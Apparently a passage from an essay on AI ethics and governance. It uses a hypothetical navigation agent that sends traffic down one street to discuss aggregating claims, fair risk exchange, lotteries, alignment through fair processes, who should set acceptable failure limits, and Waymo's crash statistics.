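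Some philosophers look for a compromise. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends adding up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. If the cut-off were a quarter, a driver would have to save at least 15 minutes to count against a resident who loses 60. The five-minute savings would then not count, however many drivers had them, and neither would the pleasure of watching football while Jones suffers. But the cut-off creates its own jump, because a million drivers who each saved 14 minutes would not outweigh the 20 residents, while 81 drivers who each saved 15 would.

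### Prospects beforehand and results afterwards

So far the same 20 people have lost every time. Suppose instead that all 1,020 people live on 51 streets, 20 to a street, and that the agent picks one street at random each day to serve as the shortcut. The 20 people on that street lose 60 minutes and the other 1,000 people gain five each. Before each draw, everyone has a 1 in 51 chance of losing 60 minutes and otherwise gains five, which is an expected gain of about 3.7 minutes per person. The total gain is still 3,800 minutes a day, so a utilitarian who looks only at minutes has no reason to prefer the draw to using the same street every day.

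Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such a policy by people's prospects before the draw (*ex ante*) or by what happens to them afterwards (*ex post*). The difference is clearest if the agent could instead draw one street in January and use it all year.

| Arrangement | Prospects beforehand, per day | Results after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Street every day | 20 people lose 60 minutes, 1,000 gain 5 | 20 people have lost 365 hours each, 1,000 have gained 30 |
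| One street drawn for the whole year | Everyone gains 3.7 minutes | 20 people have lost 365 hours each, 1,000 have gained 30 |
| A new street drawn every day | Everyone gains 3.7 minutes | Nearly everyone has gained about 23 hours |

With a daily draw, a person would end the year behind only if their street were chosen on at least 29 days. The average is about seven, and the chance of anyone reaching 29 is less than one in ten million. Over a year, then, both ways of judging favour the daily draw. Someone who judges each morning separately would still object that 20 people have just lost 60 minutes each so that others could save five minutes each. But that seems too narrow, because the same people have the rest of the year to make up the loss.

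The yearly draw is a harder case because everyone has a selfish reason to agree to it in January, so forbidding it would worsen everybody's prospects. People who judge by prospects add that ordinary life would be impossible if only results mattered. Delivery vans will sooner or later kill someone, and no customer's interest in a parcel compares with that person's death, so deliveries would have to be forbidden. Judged by prospects, they are permissible because each person accepts a tiny risk in return for a convenience she uses every week.

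Those who judge by results reply that it was already certain in January that 20 people would lose 365 hours, and only their identities were unknown. Having had good odds in January is little consolation to those people in December. Prospects also depend on how much somebody has found out. If an engineer could have seen from a map that the agent would choose Mill Street, its residents never had good odds. A developer that avoided looking at the map could still claim that, as far as it knew, everyone's chances were equal.

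An appeal to prospects is therefore much stronger when there has been a real draw. Harsanyi imagined people choosing a social order without knowing their place in it. They assume that their chance of being in any position equals the share of the population in that position. The Encyclopedia explains that they would maximise their average prospects. They would accept even the permanent use of Mill Street, since a 1 in 51 chance of living there is worth taking. Rawls gave his choosers no probabilities, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. They would refuse the permanent use of Mill Street if everyone were otherwise equally well off. The Encyclopedia questions whether either thought experiment helps with actual risks, because real people know a good deal about where they stand. A woman who has lived in Mill Street for 30 years did not have a 50 in 51 chance of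 living somewhere else.

Judging by results is hard in practice because we can't always tell who lost. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 fall ill, five because of the chemical, but nobody can say which five. A company that waited for its victims to identify themselves would never have to justify anything, but it could still explain to all 1,000 people why it had raised their risk.

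### Why a fixed group of losers matters

The same people can lose every day without anyone intending it. If a developer tells the agent to find the fastest route, and Mill Street is fastest today, it will probably be fastest tomorrow. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues, about educational opportunities, that selecting the criteria for an allocation is a judgement about justice. The same applies to the developer's instruction, though it may look purely technical.

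Repetition makes the loss worse in ways that a daily figure doesn't show. Most people recover more easily from one short night than from a year of them. Residents who can afford to leave will, and cheaper rents may then attract people with fewer choices. The drivers have little reason to support a quieter road surface because they never lie awake in Mill Street. They would probably take more interest if any of them might be the next to lose sleep.

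Rotation isn't always the best remedy, though. If double glazing kept out the noise, it would be better to keep the traffic in one street and pay for the windows, because the town would need to fit them in the homes of only 20 people instead of 1,020. People who always bear the loss need protection or compensation that people who take turns may be able to do without.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

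Cars in Mill Street also bring a slight risk of injury. If each resident's right not to be injured includes a right not to be exposed to even the slightest risk of injury, nobody may drive anywhere near other people. The philosopher Robert Nozick describes this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). One could ignore risks below some level, but Nozick points out that traditional theories of rights offer no basis for this. Under those theories, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to justify ignoring a risk just because it is small.

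According to the Encyclopedia, Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and later work that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them by others, but that this right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. In the simplest exchange, you may drive past my house, which endangers me, and I may drive past yours. In a complex society, people must also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so one district might live with a shortcut while another lives with a waste plant.

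The daily draw passes this test, but sending everyone through Mill Street fails it. Even if the residents owned cars and saved five minutes a day elsewhere, they would still be 55 minutes a day worse off. Hansson's test is less strict than Pareto's, since a person can lose from one part of the system if she gains from the whole, but stricter than Kaldor and Hicks's, since she must actually gain.

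Some people can't take part in the exchange. A blind resident bears the risk from other people's cars but can't drive one. On Hansson's view, the system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities that disease and disability cause, so the town might owe the resident subsidised taxis.

The weakest point of the criterion is the phrase "works to her advantage", which needs a comparison. Suppose the town's software saves a Mill Street resident 90 minutes a day, but she loses 60 to the shortcut. She is 30 minutes ahead of where she would be with no software, but 60 minutes behind where she would be with the same software without the shortcut. The company will prefer the first comparison, and by that standard almost any system of technology benefits almost everyone. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, so the resident can point out that her neighbours gain 95 minutes and she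 gains only 30. But we need an account of fairness, as well as these figures, to decide whether that difference is unfair.

### Broome on claims and lotteries

In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome separates claims, which are reasons to give something to a person because we owe it to her, from other reasons. His example is a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate would do the job best. Her talent is a good reason to send her, but it doesn't weaken her claim to stay alive, so it would be unfair to pick her without giving the others an equal chance of being sent. Similarly, Mill Street's being the fastest route is a reason to use it, but it doesn't weaken its residents' claim to sleep.

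Suppose the town follows Broome's rule of meeting claims in proportion to their strength. The agent can use either Mill Street, where 20 residents would each lose 60 minutes, or Dock Street, where 20 others have thicker walls and would each lose 20 minutes. If a claim's strength is proportional to the loss, Mill Street's claim to quiet is three times as strong, so it should have three quiet mornings for every one in Dock Street. Residents would lose an average of 600 minutes a day in total under this rota, compared with 400 if the agent always used Dock Street, but Dock Street would not bear the whole loss.

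A rota works here because quiet mornings can be divided. If the town is building a permanent road along one of the two streets, it can only divide the chances. When the two sides' claims are equal, an equal lottery gives each side the same chance of getting what it wants. When one claim is weaker, a weighted lottery can still give that side some chance. In this case, the road would have a three in four chance of going along Dock Street.

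*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that AI systems need some randomness for this reason. It cites their scale, shared data, and algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same software or similar models. If 50 people each judged which street had the weaker claim, they would sometimes disagree, and Dock Street would sometimes be spared. It would lose every time if 50 companies used one model that always rated its claim slightly lower.

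The strongest objection is that a lottery can impose the burden on the people it hurts most. One time in four, the road would go to Mill Street, and its residents would lose three times as much sleep as Dock Street's would have. In other cases this would be intolerable. If one dose of a medicine could either save one patient's life or cure another's headache, no doctor should draw lots, even with the odds weighted heavily towards the dying patient. Broome can accept this, because he treats fairness as one consideration that others may outweigh. But then his view needs a further principle to settle when a fair chance is worth the extra harm it risks. A lottery seems most useful when claims are nearly equal, or when the same system will make the same choice many times.

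### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

People who disagree about values will also disagree about these tests, and a developer that simply chose one would be imposing its own view. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes, as an alternative to following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless.

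They find both targets incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects many parties. If a driver intends to reach work quickly, an agent that follows her intention perfectly will take her down Mill Street, and the residents have given it no instructions to weigh against hers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2025) report that developers have widely adopted the other target, being helpful, honest and harmless, for aligning language models. This standard mentions harm, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do when helping one person harms another.

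*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which introduced the standard, describes alignment relative to a particular person or group. An assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group will try to serve that group's interests. The paper leaves open which people AI systems should be aligned with, such as users, developers or humanity. If the group consists of the drivers, the shortcut is both helpful and harmless. If it also includes the residents, no route is fully helpful to the drivers and harmless to everyone. The paper calls its account vague and unfinished and expresses hope that progress won't require certainty about such questions, but an agent that has to choose a route every morning must act on some answer to them.

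Gabriel and Keeling also think the usual case for these targets is the wrong kind. A developer could tell a driver that its agent does what she wants. That would explain to a resident why she is losing sleep, but it wouldn't justify the loss to her. Gabriel and Keeling want a justification that people with different beliefs about value could accept, and they argue that principles from a fair process can meet this standard.

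Gabriel and Keeling claim two further advantages for their account. They say the process can produce a fuller set of principles that vary with the context, so ambulances might use Mill Street at any hour and commuters only after seven. They also say the account identifies kinds of misalignment that other accounts miss. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, they suggest that an agent may fall short of alignment even if it favours nobody disproportionately. A fair process could supply part of what is missing. Two agents might send exactly the same traffic down Mill Street, one under a rule that the whole town had a fair part in making and the other under a rule written by the developer's sales team. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, this difference affects whether each agent is aligned.

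One candidate for a fair process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses a proposal by Gabriel to choose principles for AI this way, rather than collecting people's judgements on individual cases. Principles are easier for the public to understand and examine than a large set of such judgements. If the rule is that no street may carry diverted traffic more than once a week, any resident can understand and criticise it, which would be much harder with a model trained on 100,000 opinions about particular junctions.

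But the agent can't consult 1,020 people each time it plans a journey. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, which uses low-effort methods to approximate what people would agree to. They suggest that a modified version centred on impartial deliberation could help to identify principles and guide an AI system's moral reasoning. A weekly limit for each street would be a low-effort approximation of this sort. It would sometimes go wrong, for instance when a resident is dying at home and her neighbours would gladly take her street's turn.

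### People who reject the process

Some people will reject the process as well as the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied how people respond to group decisions that may go against them. Some participants trusted a procedure because they recognised it as ordinary majority voting. Several others didn't accept majority support as an explanation, and one said, "That's not a reason". One participant admitted to questioning the legitimacy of the process only when a proposal failed. Participants also found the process hollow when they could neither express their views nor see how the votes added up.

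These objections need different answers. Someone who rejects a vote only because she lost has given no argument against it, since the winners could have said the same if they had lost. Someone who wants reasons has a better case. Suppose all 1,020 people vote on the shortcut and it wins by 1,000 to 20. The residents then know how many people wanted it, but not why saving five minutes of driving should come before an hour of sleep.

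*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that people who lose should be able to get a credible second look, with an impartial reconsideration by a set deadline, an explanation in terms the authority has publicly declared, and a remedy where one is due. The aim is to make authority answerable, not to guarantee agreement. If the second look is only for show, people learn that the whole process is for show. Mill Street's residents might still refuse to accept the decision, but whether they accept it is a separate question from whether they should have to put up with it.

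The most serious challenge is a resident's claim that no vote, however fair, can entitle others to deprive her of sleep. If Gabriel and Keeling answer that the process settles the matter, 1,000 drivers can do as they like to 20 people. If they limit what the process may decide, they must justify that limit without appealing to the process. Using a second process to set the limit would raise the same problem. Gabriel himself doesn't rely on procedure alone. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI, they also require systems to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

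The process can provide some protection if it chooses general rules. People voting on a rule for Mill Street alone know whether they live there. If they vote on a rule for all 51 streets before anyone knows where the next shortcut will be, each of them has a reason to limit what a street may have to bear. But this works only if other streets are also at risk. If Mill Street is the only possible shortcut, everybody knows that a general rule about shortcuts will affect only Mill Street.

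A decision is safer when its justification doesn't depend entirely on the process used to make it. The daily draw improves everyone's prospects, leaves nearly everyone better off over a year, and exchanges burdens fairly, so a resident who rejected the vote that introduced it would still have other reasons to accept it. The permanent and unpaid use of Mill Street has only the total benefit and the hypothetical payment in its favour. If its residents also reject the process, the developer has very little left with which to justify the decision to them.

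### What a resident may ask

A developer that wants to justify the shortcut should be able to answer these questions from someone who lives in Mill Street:

- **How much do I lose, and compared with what?** The comparison should include the best alternative for her that was available, such as the same agent without the shortcut. A comparison with a town that has no software at all would hide most losses.
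- **Does anyone on the other side have as much at stake as I do?** A total of 5,000 minutes isn't enough of an answer if nobody gains more than five. An ambulance with a dying patient would be.
- **Could you have avoided this?** The developer should say whether it considered lower speeds, a later start or another route, and what each would have cost the drivers.
- **Why my street, and for how long?** "We drew your street today" is a much better answer than "yours is always the fastest".
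- **What do I get in return?** Only benefits that she receives count. The 12p that each driver could have paid doesn't.
- **Would you accept this rule if you lived here?** If the developer would agree only because its own street is too narrow for traffic, it hasn't given her a reason.
- **What would change your mind?** She might show that she loses 90 minutes instead of 60, or that half the drivers save no time. If no evidence could close the shortcut, the developer is announcing a decision, not justifying one.

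## Who should decide which failures are tolerable

Someone has to judge whether the developer's answers to a resident of Mill Street are good enough. Suppose the dispute is over how many mornings a month the navigation agent may send traffic along any one street. The developer and most of the drivers want no limit. A panel of sleep doctors and traffic engineers would allow four mornings, the town council would allow eight, and the residents would allow none. They all have the same facts, so the limit, and therefore how much sleep the residents lose, depends on who has the authority to set it.

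LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering. He argues that every benchmark contains somebody's judgement about which errors matter and what counts as good enough. We can therefore only ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. Institutions have to keep answering these questions as the system and the people around it change. He lists many institutions that could share this work, including company review boards, regulators, independent evaluators and public consultations, but he doesn't rank them.

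### Acceptance and acceptability

*Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) distinguishes two ideas. Social acceptance means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology. Ethical acceptability depends on the moral issues the technology raises, regardless of what people tolerate. The developer may reply that people have already decided, since a thousand drivers use the agent every day and nobody in Mill Street has moved out, but this reply treats social acceptance as if it were ethical acceptability.

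In one of his cases, a company asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a chemical plant, and they did. The plant was going to enrich uranium, but the company never told them exactly what kind of plant it was and gave them no estimate of the risks. It also consulted communities some way off and ignored the ones closest to the proposed sites. The nominations were a form of acceptance, but they are almost no evidence of whether the plant was acceptable.

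People may also accept a risk because they are poor. Taebi discusses plans for several countries to bury their nuclear waste at one shared site. They could then choose the safest rock, which would benefit later generations. But if a country only had to be willing to host the site, waste would tend to move from richer countries to poorer ones, which find the money harder to refuse.

A market leaves out everyone who isn't buying. Downloads of the navigation agent measure what drivers think of it, but residents who never drive can't object by refusing to download it. A majority vote includes those residents, but if they are outvoted, the size of the majority doesn't justify their loss.

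Rejection doesn't settle the matter either, since residents might refuse a hostel for refugees out of prejudice. Taebi still wants ethical judgements to take account of what people think, partly because they have a right to be informed about risks that others impose on them, and partly because they know their own surroundings. He suggests doing this through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from Rawls in which people move back and forth between judgements about particular cases, general principles and moral theories, revising each until they fit together. Residents might say that an ambulance may wake them but a commuter may not. The principle that urgent needs outrank convenience would explain both judgements, and applying it might lead them to accept an early bus that takes nurses to work. This is a sensible way to reason, but someone still has to decide whose judgements to include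 and when the fit is good enough.

### Leaving it to the developer or the user

The developer has practical advantages. It knows the software best and can correct a mistake within hours. It also has to choose thousands of settings too minor for a public meeting, such as whether to round a journey to 12 minutes or 13. If the law makes it pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to be careful. But it earns money from some answers and not others, and the residents of Mill Street can't dismiss it.

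A developer may also implicitly leave the decision to its customers. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of the US Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some of them, and 40 per cent of those were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a high-risk task, which produces more false matches.

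Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by protection. Amazon had settled the design with the customers who would use it, while the ACLU was thinking of people the police might wrongly identify. Because customers could ignore Amazon's recommended threshold, they ended up deciding how many false matches were tolerable, and the people who might be misidentified had no part in that decision.

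Users have a much better claim to decide about losses that fall only on themselves. If Maria is happy for her assistant to book cheap flights that leave at five in the morning, no panel needs to approve. Her choice carries less weight if she doesn't understand what she is giving up or has no real alternative, and she can't accept losses on other people's behalf. If each of the 1,000 drivers could decide whether to use Mill Street before dawn, the residents would have no say in whether traffic disturbs their sleep.

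### What expertise can settle

Van Lier and colleagues argue that only a mixed group of experts and practitioners can determine what a robot's role requires in a given setting and when its failures are acceptable. The argument is strong where harms are hard to see. A resident may know she is tired without knowing that the traffic is affecting her heart, and a developer may not know how a hospital ward works at night.

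Experts whose training is too narrow can miss serious harms. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, recall that car designers wrongly assumed men and women had the same vulnerabilities. The designers built seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in their cars at much higher rates than men. Vallor and Luger also mention pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen. During the COVID pandemic, these often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin.

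People who know how to build AI don't necessarily understand its dangers either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may seek the same means, such as money or computing power. It also found that 58 per cent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Some of these experts may have thought about the problems without knowing the terms, and 77 per cent of those surveyed agreed that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously. Even so, a panel of AI researchers might need safety specialists as much as it needs nurses.

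The mixed group that van Lier and colleagues propose would fill many of these gaps, but its members' knowledge doesn't give them authority over values. In the 2023 *Science* editorial *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that no group of experts, least of all one made up only of technologists, should decide alone which risks count and which values AI should serve. Legal Planet's *When “Stay In Your Lane” Is Wrong* (2021) makes a similar argument about hazardous waste. Experts may use technical risk analyses to argue that a site needs less cleaning, but how much to clean it also depends on values, which are a matter for public debate.

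Estimating how much sleep the residents lose and deciding whether the shorter journeys are worth it overlap in practice, which makes it hard to leave the first task to experts and the second to somebody else. Suppose the evidence suggests, with odds of four to one, that the shortcut raises residents' blood pressure, and the panel has to decide whether to report a danger. Waiting for stronger evidence protects drivers from a false alarm but may leave residents exposed to a real harm. LaCroix cites philosophers of science who call this inductive risk and argue that deciding how much evidence is enough always involves a value judgement. The panel can still publish the odds and how much evidence it required.

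Whoever appoints the panel also greatly influences what it says. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force says only four of its 30 members focused on safety, and the rest were there to talk about growth. If such a body voted by simple majority, the four would need the votes of 12 colleagues to pass a proposal.

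### Regulators and legislatures

A legislature can bind developers against their will, and voters can remove its members. It can also impose the same limit on competing companies, so a company that spares Mill Street doesn't lose drivers to a competitor that doesn't. A regulator can hire people to inspect the software, and can revise the limit without a new law. Dobbe and colleagues note that a handful of American cities had banned municipal agencies from using face recognition. By doing so, the cities settled a question for those agencies that Amazon and the ACLU could not settle between themselves.

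Those who have this authority won't necessarily use it well. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, providers are the first to judge their own residual risk. Elected politicians may also neglect small groups. A council with 1,020 voters has little electoral reason to protect 20 of them, though a court could help if those 20 have a legal right to quiet. A council's authority also ends at the town boundary, so if the agent sends cars through the next town, people there lose sleep under a rule made by politicians they can't vote out. Taebi raises the same problem for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which could affect people in every country.

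### The people who bear the loss

The residents know better than anyone what the traffic does to them, and they will live with the result. But a company can inform residents without consulting them. Dobbe and colleagues mention that Waymo, which runs self-driving cars, regularly published safety reports, yet residents of Phoenix complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of its test. The Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on environmental law, gives the public a right to information and to take part in decisions, though taking part does not mean having the final say.

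There are good reasons not to let the residents set the limit alone. If they set it at zero, they would be judging their own case, as the developer does when it sets no limit. They might even keep out ambulances. People with time and money also find it easier to attend meetings, so the loudest residents may not be the ones who lose most. The drivers are affected too, and if everyone affected is to decide together, the town needs a rule for how many must agree.

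### How many people must agree

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person choosing a voting rule for her group. Under any rule, the group may impose decisions that harm her, and reaching agreement takes time and bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock call the harm from such decisions external costs. Requiring a larger share of the group to agree reduces these external costs but increases the time and bargaining needed.

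*The Rule of Unanimity* describes a man who drills with more modern equipment than most of his neighbours. He may welcome a collective limit on drilling, because other people's wells impose costs on him. But if a simple majority sets each driller's quota, owners with older equipment could set quotas that favour themselves. He is entirely safe from costs imposed by others only if every member must consent. According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the reason to accept less than unanimity is the cost of getting everyone to agree.

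Some invented numbers show how the two costs produce a best rule. Let k be the share who must agree. Suppose outvoted people bear a cost of 100(1 − k) and reaching agreement costs 100k². The total is

100(1 − k) + 100k²

Raising the required share, k, by one percentage point lowers the first term by 1 unit and raises the second by about 2k units. These changes cancel out when k is 0.5, where the total is lowest, so the best rule requires half the group to agree. If the decision could hurt outvoted people more, and the first term rose to 180(1 − k), each percentage point would lower that term by 1.8 units and the best share would be 90 per cent.

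| Share who must agree | Total cost, lower stakes | Total cost, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 163 |
| 50% | 75 | 115 |
| 90% | 91 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

When the stakes are higher, requiring unanimity costs only one unit more than the best rule, while requiring only half to agree costs 16 units more. This supports requiring wider agreement for decisions that can do more damage.

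The result depends heavily on what happens when a vote fails. These figures show no loss to outvoted people under unanimity, which assumes that nobody suffers when the group blocks a proposal. That is reasonable if the agent has not yet used Mill Street. If it already does, and stopping it takes 90 per cent of the 1,020 people, any 103 of them can keep the traffic coming. The town could avoid this by requiring the agent to stop unless 90 per cent vote to let it continue, so that the people who want to impose the loss need the votes.

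High thresholds also give less protection than they seem to. The 1,000 drivers make up 98 per cent of the town, so they could approve the shortcut even if the rule required 90 per cent. The model is based on the losses a person expects when she doesn't know which decisions will go against her, but the residents of Mill Street know that this one will. They need a limit on what any majority may impose on a street, or a separate vote of their own.

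The model counts only costs to members of the group. If only the drivers voted, they could approve the shortcut unanimously, and the model would put the external costs at zero even though 20 people were lying awake. So the town has to settle who has standing before it can use the model. Unanimity also works badly for some questions even when everyone belongs to the group. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in *The Range and Extent of Collective Action* that members could hardly be expected to agree on how much income to redistribute. Many disputes over an agent are partly of this kind, because some people gain at others' expense, as when drivers get shorter journeys and other people lose sleep.

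### When developers asked the public

Developers have made some attempts to consult people outside their companies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The group roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

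*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this research model, trained on the public's principles, did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's list, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic kept its own principles for its product and later added only one of the public's, about respecting the needs of people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3.

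OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger survey, which asked over 1,000 people around the world how OpenAI's models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the participants came from more than 50 countries and that agreement with the document was 80 per cent. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, it adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase says the changes included some to the guidelines on political content. OpenAI also published the data, so outsiders can compare what people said with what the company did.

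A thousand people from 50 countries is an average of 20 per country, far too few to show what people in any one country think. A group that makes up one in 200 of the population would have about five members in the survey. An overall figure of 80 per cent also doesn't show whether the disagreement was spread evenly or came mostly from a few groups. And agreement in a survey is a form of acceptance, so Taebi's distinction applies to it.

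OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which proposals to adopt, so participants could only advise it. Anthropic also kept the final decision for itself. A developer could give participants more power by committing in advance, for example, either to adopt any change that two-thirds of participants in every region support, or to publish its reasons for refusing and let an outside body review them.

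Software can keep minority views visible in a consultation. LaCroix mentions jury learning, which models evaluators individually instead of averaging their judgements. He also mentions the "Habermas Machine", which aims to approximate democratic deliberation by bringing out competing views and letting people revise them. Both could help the town understand a disagreement over Mill Street, but somebody has to choose whose judgements to include.

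### Choosing the people who choose

Any choice of who should decide can itself be disputed. Suppose the council appoints a panel of 12 to set the monthly limit, and the residents object that nine of its members drive to work. The council offers a vote on who should sit on the panel, but the residents reply that the drivers would win that vote too. They ask for a neutral chair to settle the matter, and the drivers ask who will appoint the chair.

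Agreeing on a fair procedure would end this argument, but LaCroix doubts that it would settle everything. People with more power or expertise will have more influence over any real procedure. The software may also fail to enforce even a limit that everyone accepts. If the council allows traffic on eight mornings a month, the developer might count only mornings with more than 100 cars and send 99 cars on all the others, so traffic would still wake the residents on those mornings.

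One way to stop the regress is to rely on democratic authorities that already exist. The council's powers didn't come from a decision about navigation software, so it can act without first settling who should make such decisions. People who dislike the result already know how to challenge it, in court or at the next election. This works well for residents who have a vote and legal rights, but poorly for people in the next town, or where the authority is corrupt or silences its critics. It can also entrench old exclusions, since the people a government has always ignored are the least likely to accept its choice of decider.

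Another reply is to make each decision easy to reopen, instead of searching for a decider whom nobody disputes. Dobbe and colleagues propose channels for dissent before, during and after the value choices that go into a system. The council might allow eight mornings a month for six months, after which any ten people could demand a review by a panel that had no part in the first decision. This would limit the damage from a mistake about who should decide, though each resident could still lose 48 hours of sleep before the review began. Contesting decisions also takes time and money, which favours companies, and someone has to rule on the challenge. Above all, the approach doesn't suit irreversible harms, such as deaths caused by a hospital's rule, because the patients who died couldn't appeal.

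A town could also let the stakes determine who decides. Drivers could choose between a scenic route and a fast one, and the developer could choose its default settings. The council would decide about losses to people who don't use the agent, but no majority could approve a grave or irreversible harm to a few of them. This arrangement fits Buchanan and Tullock's result that higher external costs call for wider agreement, and keeps trivial matters out of politics. But somebody has to judge how high the stakes are. Vallor and Luger ask "'low risk' to whom?" about AI systems that governments call low-risk, and the developer would probably classify an hour's lost sleep as a minor inconvenience.

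The three replies work better together than separately. A legislature could define the classes of stakes before it knows which company or street will be involved, and let people who bear a loss challenge the class that a developer assigns to it. During a challenge, the developer would have to follow the rules for the higher class. That would slow some harmless products, and a rival might file a baseless challenge, so a reviewer would need the power to dismiss weak ones quickly.

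Some people would still dispute the legislature's right to define the classes. Their objection means that not everyone has consented to the arrangement, but it doesn't show that all arrangements are equally bad. A resident who rejects both the council and the company can still see that she can vote against the council and take it to court, but can only complain to customer service if the company sets the limit.

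## A worked judgement: self-driving cars

Driverless taxis are a good case for a full judgement because they affect many people who never ride in them and because US regulators require their operators to report crashes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest such service in the United States, in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The question is whether Waymo may keep running the service as it does now and, if not, what has to change.

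### Who could lose, and what

| Party | What they could lose | Do crash figures cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Safety | Partly |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Safety | Yes |
| Other drivers | Safety, and time behind a stalled car | Safety only |
| Emergency crews | Minutes on the way to a fire or a patient | No |
| Residents | Sleep and quiet | No |
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | Income | No |

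Passengers and Waymo are principals. The other stakeholders are third parties, and most of them can't avoid the cars. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief said her department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its crews' way. A year later, people living beside a Waymo car park in the city complained that the cars honked at one another at four in the morning.

All these parties have standing because each has an important interest at stake. That includes the taxi drivers, although, like the warehouse's competitor, they have no claim to keep their customers. Children who travel by school bus need to be listed separately. They depend on every driver to wait when they cross the road from a stopped bus, and a figure for pedestrians in general could hide a failure to wait.

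### Injuries by type of road user

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes that injured someone | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
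| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent rarer, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that police never hear of. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The pedestrian figure is unlikely to be luck, because seven crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about 14, far below 93.

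These figures are Waymo's own, but they come from crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and anyone can download the data. Waymo staff used the same method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). According to Waymo, the study found reductions in injury crashes of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent each for cyclists and motorcyclists. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that driverless Waymos were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

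The totals make driverless cars look safer for passengers than they are, because many of the cars that crash are empty. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. This accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Airbag deployments are a better guide to passenger safety, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. They went off in Waymo's own cars 0.05 times per million miles, against 1.06 for human drivers. An empty car can injure a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one, so empty cars can't explain the pedestrian figure.

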